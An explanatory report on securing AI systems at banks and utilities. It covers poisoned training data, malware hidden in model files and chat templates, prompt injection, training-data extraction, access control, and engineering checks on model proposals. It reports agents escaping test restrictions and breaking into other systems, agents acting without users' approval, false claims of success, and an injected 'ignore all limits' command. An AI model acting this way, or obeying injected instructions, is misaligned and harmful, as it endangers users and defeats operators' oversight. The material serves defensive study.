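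Other datasets are snapshots of sites that the public can edit. The agencies cite an analysis that found attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia by timing their edits to the snapshots. Publishers can copy pages in random order, or freeze edits long enough for volunteers to review them. The agencies concede that reviewers may miss subtle changes.

Crawled data, which software gathers by following links, is the hardest to vet because nobody curates it and there is no original version to hash. The agencies recommend checking it by consensus, for example by trusting an image's caption only if many websites use the same one. This works poorly on specialist subjects, and automated comments like those Graf and colleagues studied could fake agreement across many pages. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use crawled data.

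That advice is hard to apply to a purchased model, since the buyer never sees its training text. The agencies say buyers should strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that the supplier's systems are free of known compromised data. A supplier that never checked for compromised data could honestly sign this, because the certificate covers only what is known. The agencies also want suppliers to provide test results for their filters, which would be better evidence.

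### Malicious model files

A model file can carry ordinary malware as well as poisoned parameters. The malware risk is greatest with Pickle, a format that stores instructions for rebuilding a model. The computer follows these instructions when it loads the file, so an attacker can add one that runs a command. Two newer formats, Safetensors and GGUF, store only data.

Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories (folders of model files) created on Hugging Face in the year to June 2026. Of these, 9.3% contained Pickle files, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a buyer can't treat the format itself as a sign of malice.

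In one study, scanners that inspect Pickle files before loading flagged many harmless files or missed attacks. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged about 25% of harmless files, and Fickling flagged over 99%. ModelScan flagged only 4%, but it could read just 70% of the files and missed every example of an attack that the researchers had newly discovered. None of the three could read a set of files whose packaging hid the Pickle instructions from scanners but not from AI software.

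Qin and colleagues built their own scanner, also called DITTO, which traces what each instruction would do without running it. In a separate test set, it caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. The results are impressive, but the team chose the test files, and zero misses in 92 is also compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%.

Even a 0.7% false positive rate produces mostly false alarms when malicious files are rare. If one file in 10,000 were malicious, a scan of all 10,000 would produce one real alert and about 70 false ones.

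Choosing a safer format avoids the Pickle problem, but the files can still carry malware. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. In two of them, the attacker had hidden a remote-control program at the end of the GGUF file, which AI software doesn't read. The attacker then changed the chat template, a small script that arranges each prompt, so that the model printed a command to unpack the program. The malware starts only if a person or an agent runs that command. The title counts downloads as victims, though not every download necessarily led to an infection.

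According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model File* (2026), the other three models were designed to get coding agents with command-line access to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". Five in 3.3 million is a tiny share, but it includes only what the scan could recognise.

Some repositories include extra code that the user must agree to run. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes models whose settings pointed to an attacker's code, which ran before the computer had read any parameters. One model had no parameters, yet Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog, the security firm that found them, saw no sign of real victims. The grid operator could refuse models that need bundled code and load any others on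 an isolated computer first.

### Fixed versions

The attacker behind the two GGUF files published the hidden program first and added the command that unpacks it in an update on 26 November 2026. ThreatRoundup notes that earlier downloads contain the program but not the command. A company server that fetched the latest version at every restart could have installed the update without anyone deciding to.

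The operator can prevent this by keeping the approved file and its hash in its own storage and installing the model only from there. Any update then goes through quarantine like a new file. Keeping to one version does not make the approved file clean, and an early copy of these models would still have contained the malware.

A file that passes a hash check can still download new commands when it runs. The script in the fake Privacy Filter took its commands from an outside website, so the attackers could change them without changing the repository or the script's hash. The computer that runs the model should therefore have no outgoing internet connection unless it needs one.

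A bank that uses a model on a supplier's computers does not have the model file, so it cannot hash the file to check for changes. It can ask for a named version and advance notice of changes, but it has to trust the supplier that the version has stayed the same.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software and where they came from. If researchers report a malicious component, a company with good SBOMs can search them for the component's name or hash and find the affected systems within minutes. The SBOMs would not have revealed the malware before that report.

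On 29 July 2026 CISA and partner agencies published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which sets a new baseline for what an SBOM should contain for all software. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* counts ten new fields, including a hash for each component and the author's signature. An SBOM must also list components within components. Suppliers should distinguish information they lack from information they are withholding, so that buyers know whether it is worth pressing for an answer. The baseline does not cover confirming that an SBOM is accurate, according to Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026).

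CISA refers to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's May guidance (2026) for the AI-specific parts of an SBOM. The guidance groups an SBOM's contents into seven clusters: the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Model entries include the model's hash, version and lineage (the earlier models it was built from). Dataset entries cover the data's origin, possible bias and sensitivity (IT-Administrator, *G7 fordert mehr Einblick in KI-Systeme*).

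The G7 guidance is voluntary, and suppliers may find parts of it hard to follow. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs until July 2025, liked many of the clusters but told Infosecurity Magazine that many were "hard to measure or even hard to define" consistently across organisations. Two honest suppliers could describe "possible bias" quite differently, whereas anyone can check a hash. Buyers in Europe may soon have more leverage. Trent (2026), in *SBOMs Under Pressure*, expects the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to make SBOMs a compliance matter when it applies in full on 11 December 2027.

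### Questions about origin and suppliers

In October 2026, US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. The regulators were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do about that technology.

A language model service that runs abroad receives a bank's data, and CISA and its partners warn that foreign companies may have to obey their governments' orders. An open model on the bank's own computers with no outgoing connection sends nothing abroad. It could still contain a backdoor, as could a model from any country, and no test reliably rules one out.

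A bank may not know that a model it uses is derived from a Chinese one, because developers often fine-tune Chinese models and publish them under new names. The lineage entry in a software bill of materials (SBOM) is useful for this reason. A model's country of origin can also be misleading. One of the malicious GGUF repositories was named after Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, but the account that published the altered file had added the malware.

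The OT guidance has a longer list of demands for suppliers that build AI into their equipment. Besides control over the AI features and a contract that describes them, CISA and its partners tell operators to ask for:

- an SBOM, with details of where the AI models come from and where they run;
- a policy on whether the supplier may train on the operator's data, where it stores that data and how it encrypts it;
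- a version that works on site, without a constant connection to the supplier;
- proof of regular security audits, unless the operator does its own;
- notice if the supplier finds that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

The last demand goes beyond ordinary practice. Suppliers commonly announce security flaws in their software, but a model that recommends the wrong switching order may have no such flaw, and a customer might otherwise never hear about the problem. The clause on training also has a technical basis. The agencies point out that voltage or pressure readings normally lose their value quickly, but a model trained on them may retain traces of the data for much longer.

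### What a small utility can check

A water utility with two IT staff can compare a hash or verify a signature in minutes with free software. It can also download models only from the developer's own account, require a safer file format and keep a copy of the approved version. None of these steps needs AI expertise, and the source check would have stopped the fake Privacy Filter.

Reviewing documents takes far longer. If the utility has 400 and each takes 20 minutes, an engineer would need 133 hours, or more than three working weeks. The utility could start with the 30 procedures that could damage equipment or make the water unsafe, which would take only ten hours, and leave the other 370 documents out of the index until someone has time to review them.

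A small utility's staff can't check what a supplier's model learned in pretraining, or whether it has a backdoor. Large banks can't check this fully either, but they can hire testers and threaten to take their business elsewhere. A small utility has little bargaining power on its own. Trade associations could put these questions to a supplier on behalf of hundreds of members, and they already have channels for sharing the answers. WaterISAC, which distributes security information to water utilities, passed on the G7 guidance in *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* (2026) within two days of its publication.

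The utility could also use a model that runs on the supplier's computers, so its staff would not have to check the files. The utility would still have to trust the training data, and it would also have to trust the supplier to protect its data and announce every version change.

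## Access to data, tools and accounts

A bank can vet every document in its search index for trustworthiness and still show an employee one she has no right to read. Access control, which determines who may use a document, is harder with an assistant because the assistant usually reads the document first, through its own account, and then gives the user some version of the contents.

### The confused deputy

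In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a fault at a company that sold computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it even though the customer had no permission to change it. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it ran on behalf of both the company and the customer and used the company's authority to carry out the customer's request.

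Companies recreate this fault when they connect an assistant to their records through one account that can read everything any user might need. If the database checks only that account's permissions, an employee who can't open the payroll folder can find out what her manager earns by asking the assistant. Outsiders can exploit the account too, as in EchoLeak, where a stranger's email could make Copilot look up internal data. A language model is easier to misuse than Hardy's compiler because anyone who can get text into the prompt can influence what the model requests.

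Adding "do not reveal salaries" to the standing instructions is a weak fix, because the model can still read the salaries and a user may get it to reveal them. Ordinary software has to check permissions before the model receives any data.

### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

The usual remedy is to give the assistant its own identity and to make each request carry the user's identity as well. For the payment-investigation assistant, it could work like this:

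1. The investigator signs in, and the bank's identity service confirms who she is.
2. The application requests a token, which is a signed digital pass. The token names both the investigator and the assistant, covers only the case she has open, and expires after ten minutes.
3. The application attaches the token to each tool call. The model never sees the token, so no one can trick it into printing it.
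4. The payment database checks the signature, the expiry time and the permissions before it returns a record.

The database should allow only what passes three tests at once:

allowed = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

Here *U* is what the user may do, *A* is what the assistant may do and *T* is what the task needs. The investigator may approve refunds but the assistant may not, so it cannot approve one on her behalf. The assistant may read the accounts of the bank's own staff when a senior investigator asks, but it cannot show them to a junior one. If the case concerns two customers, *T* excludes all other customers' records, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot make the assistant fetch a third customer's history. The instruction could still make the assistant misuse those two customers' records.

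Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. If the theft happens at a random moment, a 90-day password stays valid for another 45 days on average, and a ten-minute token for another five minutes. Short lifetimes don't protect against a hidden instruction, because it takes effect while the assistant is using a valid token.

Some agents, such as those that write nightly outage summaries, run without a user. They need their own narrow permissions, and only people allowed to read all the source records should be able to read the summary.

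Banks have begun to give agents separate identities. *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* (PYMNTS, June 2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that some agents had company logins and BNY restricted its agents' access to company-wide information. In a submission to the FSB, JPMorgan Chase suggests giving agents individual identifiers and, in some cases, recording which person or program invoked or approved each one. ExecutiveGov reports that the NSA now recommends continuous checks on users, devices and communications in OT, on the assumption that an intruder may already be inside the network.

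### A question about a company in merger talks

Suppose a research analyst at a bank covers Norvale Foods, whose shares trade at $31. Another department of the bank is secretly advising one of Norvale's rivals, which plans to offer $42 a share for it. The analyst must not learn this, because she publishes forecasts that investors trade on. She asks the bank's search assistant, "What should I know about Norvale before I update my forecast?"

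The index contains Norvale's public accounts, her own department's notes and the advisory team's memo about the bid. If the bank filters before the search, the software first selects the documents she may open and then ranks only those:

results = the *k* best matches within *D*ᵤ, where *D*ᵤ is the set of documents that user *u* may read

The memo is never among the documents the software ranks. If the bank filters the answer instead, the software ranks every document, the model reads the memo, and a filter then checks the model's answer for confidential information.

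Filtering the assistant's answer comes too late to keep the memo confidential. The filter may delete the sentence about the $42 offer, but the rest of the answer can still reflect it. For example, the model might advise against cutting the forecast this month, and nothing in that advice would look confidential. The memo may also have reached places the filter doesn't cover, such as the prompt log, the assistant's memory or a supplier's computers. If the assistant can search the web, it may already have sent the words "Norvale takeover" to an outside search engine.

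A refusal can also reveal the deal. If the assistant answers questions about forty food companies but says it can't discuss Norvale, the analyst can guess why. The assistant should reply as it would if the memo did not exist.

| Where the check happens | What the model reads | What the analyst may still learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Only documents she may open | What those documents reveal in combination |
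| After the search, before the prompt | Only documents she may open | That something is missing, if the list is short |
| After the answer | The confidential memo | Advice based on the memo, or the existence of a deal from a refusal |

Checking permissions after the search but before building the prompt keeps restricted memos from the model, but it can weaken the answer. If three of the five best matches are advisory memos the user isn't allowed to read, the model receives only two passages, even though the index contains other useful documents the user is allowed to read.

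Filtering before the search works only if the permissions are correct. Many companies have old folders that someone opened to all staff, and a good search tool makes those files easier to find. The search index's copy of the permissions can also go out of date. If the advisory team restricts a file at 10 a.m. and the index updates its permissions at midnight, the file stays searchable for 14 hours. The application can prevent this by checking the user's permission for each result in the original system just before adding it to the prompt.

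Checks on individual documents cannot stop an assistant from combining harmless ones. The analyst may be allowed to see room bookings, travel plans and the names of colleagues who have stopped taking calls about Norvale, and together these could suggest a deal. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June that supervisors were asking whether banks' AI tools could access or infer data beyond authorised limits. A bank can reduce the risk by giving the assistant fewer sources, but this also makes it less useful.

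### Records that a model has memorised

Permission checks on documents don't cover text that a model has learned. Suppose the bank fine-tunes a model on old merger memos so that its drafts follow the house style. The model's parameters have no access lists, so anyone who can use the model can try to extract what it learned from the memos.

Models memorise some passages because reproducing them exactly helps predict the next token, especially when a passage appears repeatedly. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that a sequence appearing ten times in the training data was generated about 1,000 times as often as one appearing once. Company email is full of such repetition because each reply usually quotes the messages before it.

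A bank can measure memorisation by planting invented secrets in the training data. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, ranked every possible value of a planted secret by how likely the model found it, and defined

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the true value)

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. If the model ranks the true code first, the code's exposure is about 13.3, the maximum. If the model ranks it 5,000th, exposure is 1, roughly what chance would produce. High exposure for invented codes is a sign that the model may have memorised real ones.

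Memorised text can also survive a supplier's safety training. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, which eventually led it to output training text. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages for about $200. Suppliers have since replaced the models in these experiments, so current rates may differ.

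As with a poisoned record, deleting the source file does not remove the passage from the model. Unlearning methods try to remove chosen material without retraining from scratch, but they may only hide it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. On average, the models still had 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 83% after the researchers stored the parameters at lower precision, a common way to save memory. Records that only some users may see are therefore better kept out of the training data and in a search index, where the bank can control access to them and delete them.

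### Rules on inside information, customer data and grid systems

US securities law requires brokers to maintain and enforce written policies against the misuse of important non-public information. Banks do this with information barriers, which separate staff who know about a deal from those who trade or publish research. The law doesn't mention language models, but a shared assistant that can read files from both sides would defeat the barrier. When compliance staff let a named person cross it for a particular deal, the assistant's permissions have to change for that person and deal, then be restored afterwards.

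Federal security guidelines tell banks to consider controls that let only authorised people access customer data, and to require service providers by contract to protect it suitably. According to *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026), examiners now ask how this works with AI, including whether suppliers' subcontractors meet comparable standards and how the bank would disentangle itself from a compromised supplier.

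Grid operators must follow NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which protect information that someone could use to break into or threaten the computer systems that run the high-voltage grid. For high-impact and many medium-impact systems, operators must authorise each person's access to this information based on need, check those authorisations at least every 15 months, and remove a departing employee's access by the end of the next day.

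NERC's definition also covers information that becomes sensitive when combined. A single network address without context is generally not protected, but a collection of addresses can be. An assistant that gathers forty addresses from maintenance notes into one list may therefore create a protected document from unprotected ones. The outage-planning assistant mostly handles information about lines and transformers, which the definition doesn't cover, though it might cover notes about a control system's network.

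### Hosting on site and with a vendor

Diablo Canyon hosts its document search on site, while the California ISO relies on a vendor for Genie. On-site hosting keeps prompts, documents and tokens on computers that the operator controls. But the operator also has to patch those computers and monitor its own administrators, and a vendor with a full-time security team may do this work better.

An operator that encrypts its files still has to trust the vendor. The vendor can store encrypted files without being able to read them, but its computers ordinarily have to decrypt a prompt to run the model on it. Under NERC's standards, a person has access to protected information only if they can both obtain it and use it. The operator therefore has to authorise vendor staff who can view decrypted prompts, but not staff who only hold an encrypted backup without the key. A contract should state who can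 view decrypted prompts and how long the vendor keeps them.

Neither arrangement solves the confused deputy problem. If the bank ran its assistant on its own servers through a single account with access to all its data, the analyst could still learn about the Norvale bid.

### Customers bring their own agents

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can browse, fill in forms and make purchases. Some customers gave agents like this their banking passwords. An agent that logs in with a customer's password has no identity of its own, so the bank treats it as the customer and lets it do everything she can.

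Four large US firms set out their positions between 13 and 20 October, according to the law firm Hunton. Hunton refers to four blocks in its summary but lists only three in its table, which shows Wells Fargo changing its terms instead.

| Firm | Position on agents that use a customer's login | What it still allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocked | Read-only data through approved connectors such as Plaid |
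| Charles Schwab | Blocked | Controlled connections, in development, that can't move money |
| Citigroup | Blocked | Limited read-only data through certain connectors |
| Wells Fargo | No general block; the customer bears the risk | Agent access, which the bank may restrict |

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced the bank's position on 13 October and warned that there could be thousands of "rogue agents". Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, followed the next day. According to Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*, he said Schwab blocked major agents ten to twenty times a week, which is very few for a firm with trillions of dollars in client assets.

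Schwab plans to connect outside models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to tools and data. A customer's chosen model could read a balance or look up research. As IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out, MCP doesn't make a connection read-only, so protection would depend on the permissions Schwab sets.

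Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* tells customers that from 24 November the bank may treat an AI agent's requests as the customer's own. Realtid's *Bankerna* reports that customers must also keep proof that they have withdrawn an agent's access and show it if the bank asks. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi's new terms make customers responsible even if someone hacks the agent, but add no liability for customers who use Citi's own AI tools.

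Courts may not accept all of this. Federal rules limit a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, and a bank can't remove that protection by contract. The protection generally doesn't cover transfers by someone the customer gave her password to, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. How the rules apply is less clear when an agent with permission to read a balance sends money instead. Hill (2026) reports in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that lawyers expect such cases to test consumer-protection law.

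On 22 October, Axios reported that some agents appeared to have acted without their users' approval. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* gives the example of an agent that phoned a bank to complain without consulting the account holder. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money in the activity that Axios and Reuters described.

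### Security and competition

The security case for the blocks rests on the confused deputy problem. If a customer gives an agent her password so that it can review her spending, the agent can also add a payee and send a wire. Hidden instructions on a web page might trick it into doing so, and the bank's records would attribute the actions to the customer alone. Sharing the password also weakens the second step of a login, such as a code sent to her phone, because she has to help the agent complete it. Wire transfers are hard to reverse, so she may not recover the money even if she discovers the mistake the next morning.

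The competition argument is that the same blocks protect the banks' cheapest source of money, low-interest deposits. US checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while some alternatives pay between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $10,000 in checking earns about $10 a year, and would earn $400 if an agent moved the money to an account paying 4%. The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*, citing the Financial Times, puts non-interest-bearing deposits at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo at $1.6 trillion. Paying 3% on those balances would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings.

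That is a worst case, since it assumes the banks would pay the higher rate on every dollar. *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* (Pan, 2026) reports that Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the fear "completely overdone" and argued that customers can already move quickly to a better rate online. But many don't bother, and an agent would do it for them. In The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*, Danny Lohrfink of the software company Wealth.com says the effort of switching keeps cash in accounts where banks can lend it out at higher rates. He also thinks agents shouldn't move money unsupervised, which is compatible with that view.

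JPMorgan's own plans make the commercial motive more plausible. The bank is piloting Smart Cash, a tool that forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts*. The bank can control and test its own tool, which is a real security difference from outside agents. But it can also choose which accounts the tool considers, and an outside agent might choose a competitor's account.

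Security is a convincing reason for banks to refuse password sharing, but a weaker reason to refuse all outside agents that move money. A bank could issue an agent a token that allows transfers only between accounts the customer has already verified as hers, up to an amount she sets. A thief would gain little from such a token, though a badly timed transfer could still make the customer miss a bill. If banks let their own agents make these transfers but keep refusing outside agents that meet the same security requirements, competition will explain the refusal better than security does. In October most of these systems were still in development, so it was too early to tell.

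David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that an agent acting with a customer's permission was not committing a cyberattack, and offered the compromise that banks wanting limits could grant read-only access, according to CBS News. Read-only access prevents an agent from stealing money directly, but the agent could still leak a full transaction history. It also leaves most of the inconvenience, because the customer has to make each transfer herself.

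Federal rules may settle part of the dispute. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) required banks to share a customer's data, without charge, with third parties the customer had authorised. A court blocked enforcement, and in August 2026 the bureau sent a replacement proposal to the White House for review. The bureau is reconsidering fees and who may represent a consumer, among other issues, according to Mondaq's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 “Open Banking” Proposal To OIRA For Review*. JPMorgan has already won a 2025 dispute over fees with Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts. That dispute ended in a paid agreement, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*.

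### Banks restrict their own agents

On 23 November, Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were also tightening controls on the agents they had built. The story, which relies on unnamed sources, ran in Hindustan Times as *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*. The banks were reacting to incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped test restrictions and broke into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. No bank had suffered such an incident, but several set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems.

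According to those sources, banks are separating agents from critical systems, restricting their credentials and managing their access through the same identity programmes used for staff. They are also keeping test environments separate from the systems that run daily business. One source said banks were limiting how long an agent can run and preventing it from accessing passwords. Some of these controls already existed, and banks have since tested or extended them.

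The Reuters report doesn't name the banks or give the number of agents affected. Managing agents like employees also has a practical limit. A bank might review a clerk's access once a year because her job changes slowly, but a developer can connect the payment-investigation assistant to a new database in an afternoon. The bank therefore needs to review the assistant's permissions whenever someone adds a tool or data source.

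## Limits on what the model can change

Permissions determine which actions an assistant may take, but a permitted action can still be wrong at a given moment. For example, opening a power line is routine when neighbouring lines have spare capacity but dangerous otherwise. Operators can add limits outside the model that block a harmful action regardless of why the model requested it.

### Separating the plant network

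An assistant on the business network can't open a breaker if its computer has no network path to the breaker's controller. CISA and its partners recommend that the plant network push out any data the business network needs, using one-way transfer and audited staging buffers.

For the outage-planning assistant, this design could work as follows:

1. A computer inside the plant network collects the line flows and breaker positions that the assistant needs and leaves out everything else.
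2. It sends them over a one-way link. In the strictest version, a data diode, the plant side has only a transmitter and the business side has only a receiver, so nothing can travel back.
3. The file arrives in a staging buffer, a server between the two networks. Software there checks the file's format and logs what arrived and who read it.
4. The assistant reads the copy in the buffer. An attacker who takes over the assistant gets the copied data but no route into the plant.

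The main drawback is delay. Suppose the copy leaves the plant at 2 a.m. and a line fails at 9 a.m. If the coordinator asks about the Eastfield transformer at 3 p.m., the assistant is using 13-hour-old data that still lists the failed line as available. Sending a copy every five minutes would remove most of the delay, but it would also put more sensitive data outside the plant. The assistant also can't request a reading that the plant didn't export. Because a data diode carries data only one way, the business side can't report a damaged file, so the plant may have to send everything twice.

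Data that is five minutes old is fine for planning tomorrow's outages but may be useless for controlling a process. CISA and its partners warn that AI systems may miss the strict timing requirements of operational technology (OT) and that cloud hosting can add to the delay. This is one reason they give for limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved.

Some old systems can't be isolated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems, according to John Strand, owner of the firm Black Hills Information Security, whom The IT Nerd quotes in *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026). Some new devices with built-in AI need an internet connection, which reopens a path that the operator had closed.

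US agencies published a guide to OT security in April 2026 that addresses some of these difficulties. It covers the limitations of old equipment and how to divide a network into zones with defined conduits between them, according to *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology* (Jamison, 2026). A water utility that can't isolate its whole plant could start with a zone for the controllers that add chemicals.

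### Checking a proposal with an engineering program

If an operator wants to use a model's output to change how equipment runs, the model can propose the change and an ordinary engineering program can check it. The model has no credentials for the equipment, and only the checking program can release a command.

Suppose three identical lines carry 240 MW from a power station to a town. Each line has a rating of 100 MW, which is the most it can safely carry. The power divides equally, so each line carries 80 MW. A contractor's note leads the model to propose opening one line for maintenance, and the program calculates the load on each of the other two:

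240 MW / 2 = 120 MW

This is above the rating, so the program refuses. In general, if *n* identical lines with rating *R* share a total load *T*, opening one is acceptable only if

*T* / (*n* − 1) ≤ *R*

For these three lines, the total load would have to be 200 MW or less. The program never reads the contractor's note, so no wording in the note can change the result.

A format check would have missed the overload, because "open line 2" is a valid command. Real networks need a more elaborate calculation than this one because their lines differ and form loops. Engineers use a power-flow solver, a program that computes the flow on every line from the laws of physics.

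*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tested such a check on a standard model network with 14 connection points. The program releases an action only if the command is well formed and is predicted to keep the network connected and within its limits. Otherwise it blocks the action, lists the limits the action would break, and passes the case to a person or a separately certified controller. In 500 trials under attack, 421 of the proposed actions were unsafe.

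| Safeguard | Unsafe actions released |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Format check | 421 |
| Filter for signs of an attack in the text | 210 |
| Power-flow check | 0 |

Rafy used the same grid calculation to label actions as unsafe and to check them, so the zero mainly confirms that the software follows its own rules, as he acknowledges. The proposals also came from a random generator, which he set to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time under attack, so the experiment can't show how often a real language model would propose one.

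Rafy's more useful test gave the checker wrong information. When true loads differed from the measured ones by up to 20%, the checker approved 5.63% of the unsafe actions. When the true line ratings were 20% below the ones on record, it approved 30.09%. Load errors probably led to fewer wrong approvals because some were too high and others too low, whereas the rating errors all overstated how much power the lines could carry.

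A wrong rating can get past the check. If the three lines carry a total of 190 MW, opening one puts 95 MW on each of the others, and the program approves because the recorded rating is 100 MW. But if hot weather has cut the true rating to 80 MW, both remaining lines are overloaded by 15 MW. The operator could cover an error of this size by having the program refuse anything above 80% of the recorded rating. Maintenance would then have to wait whenever the total load exceeded 160 MW, instead of 200 MW.

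The checker also depends on properly vetted data. If it took the Eastfield transformer's limit from the loading guide with the mistaken 150% rating, it would approve the same dangerous loads that the assistant would recommend.

### How well language models use power-flow solvers

A solver can also supply the numbers in a model's answer. In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) asked three recent models to work out the flows in four test networks, with and without a solver. They varied the loads at random so that the models couldn't reproduce published answers.

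| Connection points in the network | Average error per line without a solver | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2.3 to 5.2 MW | under 0.003 MW |
| 30 | 6.4 to 10.9 MW | under 0.003 MW |
| 57 | 31.1 to 40.6 MW | under 0.003 MW |
| 118 | 53.7 to 98.8 MW | under 0.003 MW |

On the largest network, the worst average error was nearly the full rating of one of the lines to the town. The tiny errors in the last column are expected because the correct answers came from the same solver. They show that the models called the solver properly and copied its numbers accurately.

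*VeraGrid-Agent* (Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi, 2026) reports a similar gap on 150 multiple-choice questions about a small distribution network. Seven models answered between 41.3% and 49.3% correctly without a solver, when guessing would give 25%, and between 97.3% and 100% with access to one. Eight of the 1,050 answers in the solver condition were wrong. In one, the model hadn't used the solver. In the other seven, the solver ran correctly but the model misinterpreted the task or the result. An operator should therefore see the solver's output beside the model's summary.

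Proposing a good repair is much harder than reporting a number. Rojas and colleagues tested an agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 39 scenarios, most of them with faults such as failed lines and overloads. The agent could try a change, run the solver and try again. It cleared every violation in 17 scenarios, succeeding in 61.5% of those on the smallest network and 23.1% on the largest. With no solver and only one attempt, the same model cleared three scenarios, so the extra attempts may explain some of the improvement. The researchers counted violations by running the solver on the final network, so false claims of success did not affect the results.

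For a safety check, the program also has to get its description of the network from somewhere other than the model. In Tripathi and colleagues' system, the model writes the solver's input file, which is convenient for answering questions. But *PFAgent* (2026) warns that general-purpose models can silently alter network details when they write code for such studies. If the model's file listed four lines to the town instead of three, opening one would appear to leave 80 MW on each of the others. The solver would do the arithmetic correctly but on the wrong network, and the action would pass the check.

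The model shouldn't choose which cases to check, either. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti et al., 2026) uses the term "false-safe" for an unsupported claim that an unsafe case is secure. In the benchmark, an agent has to find the most dangerous pairs of simultaneous line failures, but it may test only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Its report could be accurate about all 80 and still omit the most dangerous pair. A hidden evaluator therefore calculates the results for all 1,035 and counts the dangerous pairs that the agent missed or reported without testing. A grid operator could similarly set a fixed list of cases that every proposal has to pass.

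Such checks seem uncommon in research systems. Rafy compared four earlier grid agents that could carry out actions, including GridMind and Grid-Agent from 2025. None reported a fixed program that tested the physical effect of each action before the action was released.

### Fixed limits on commands

Some equipment needs only a few simple limits. *APEXA* (2026) describes an agent that moves motors at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays for research. Before any motor moves, the control server runs five checks on things such as allowed positions, speed, and any move of more than half the motor's range. The test scenarios included an injected instruction to ignore all limits and move to position 999. No unsafe command got through in 200 tests with four models.

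Limits of this kind can't determine whether an action makes sense. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a similar filter for a physics laboratory. The filter enforces caps on radio-frequency power, for example, but doesn't assess whether the experiment is worth running. Likewise, a utility's filter could confirm that a pump speed is within range without checking whether a crew is working on the pipe.

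### Limits on payments

A bank can limit an agent's payments by recipient and amount, and require another person's approval. The payment system has to enforce these rules because a forged email may cause the model to violate its standing instructions.

A list of allowed recipients is the strictest limit. If the agent can pay only accounts on the list, a thief must first get his own account added. The agent must therefore be unable to edit the list, and the staff who can edit it should confirm each new account with its owner by phone. The list doesn't prevent the agent from paying the right supplier the wrong amount or making the same payment twice.

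A limit on each payment is easy to get around. Suppose an agent may send up to $10,000 at a time, and a hidden instruction tells it to send $9,000 ten times. Every payment passes, and the bank loses $90,000. The bank also needs a cumulative limit, so that the system allows a payment of amount *a* only if

*a* ≤ *L* and *S* + *a* ≤ *C*

where *L* is the limit for one payment, *S* is the total already sent in the period and *C* is the limit for the period. With *C* set at $25,000 a day, the attack stops early:

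| Payment | Total if allowed | Limit of $10,000 each | With a $25,000 daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|
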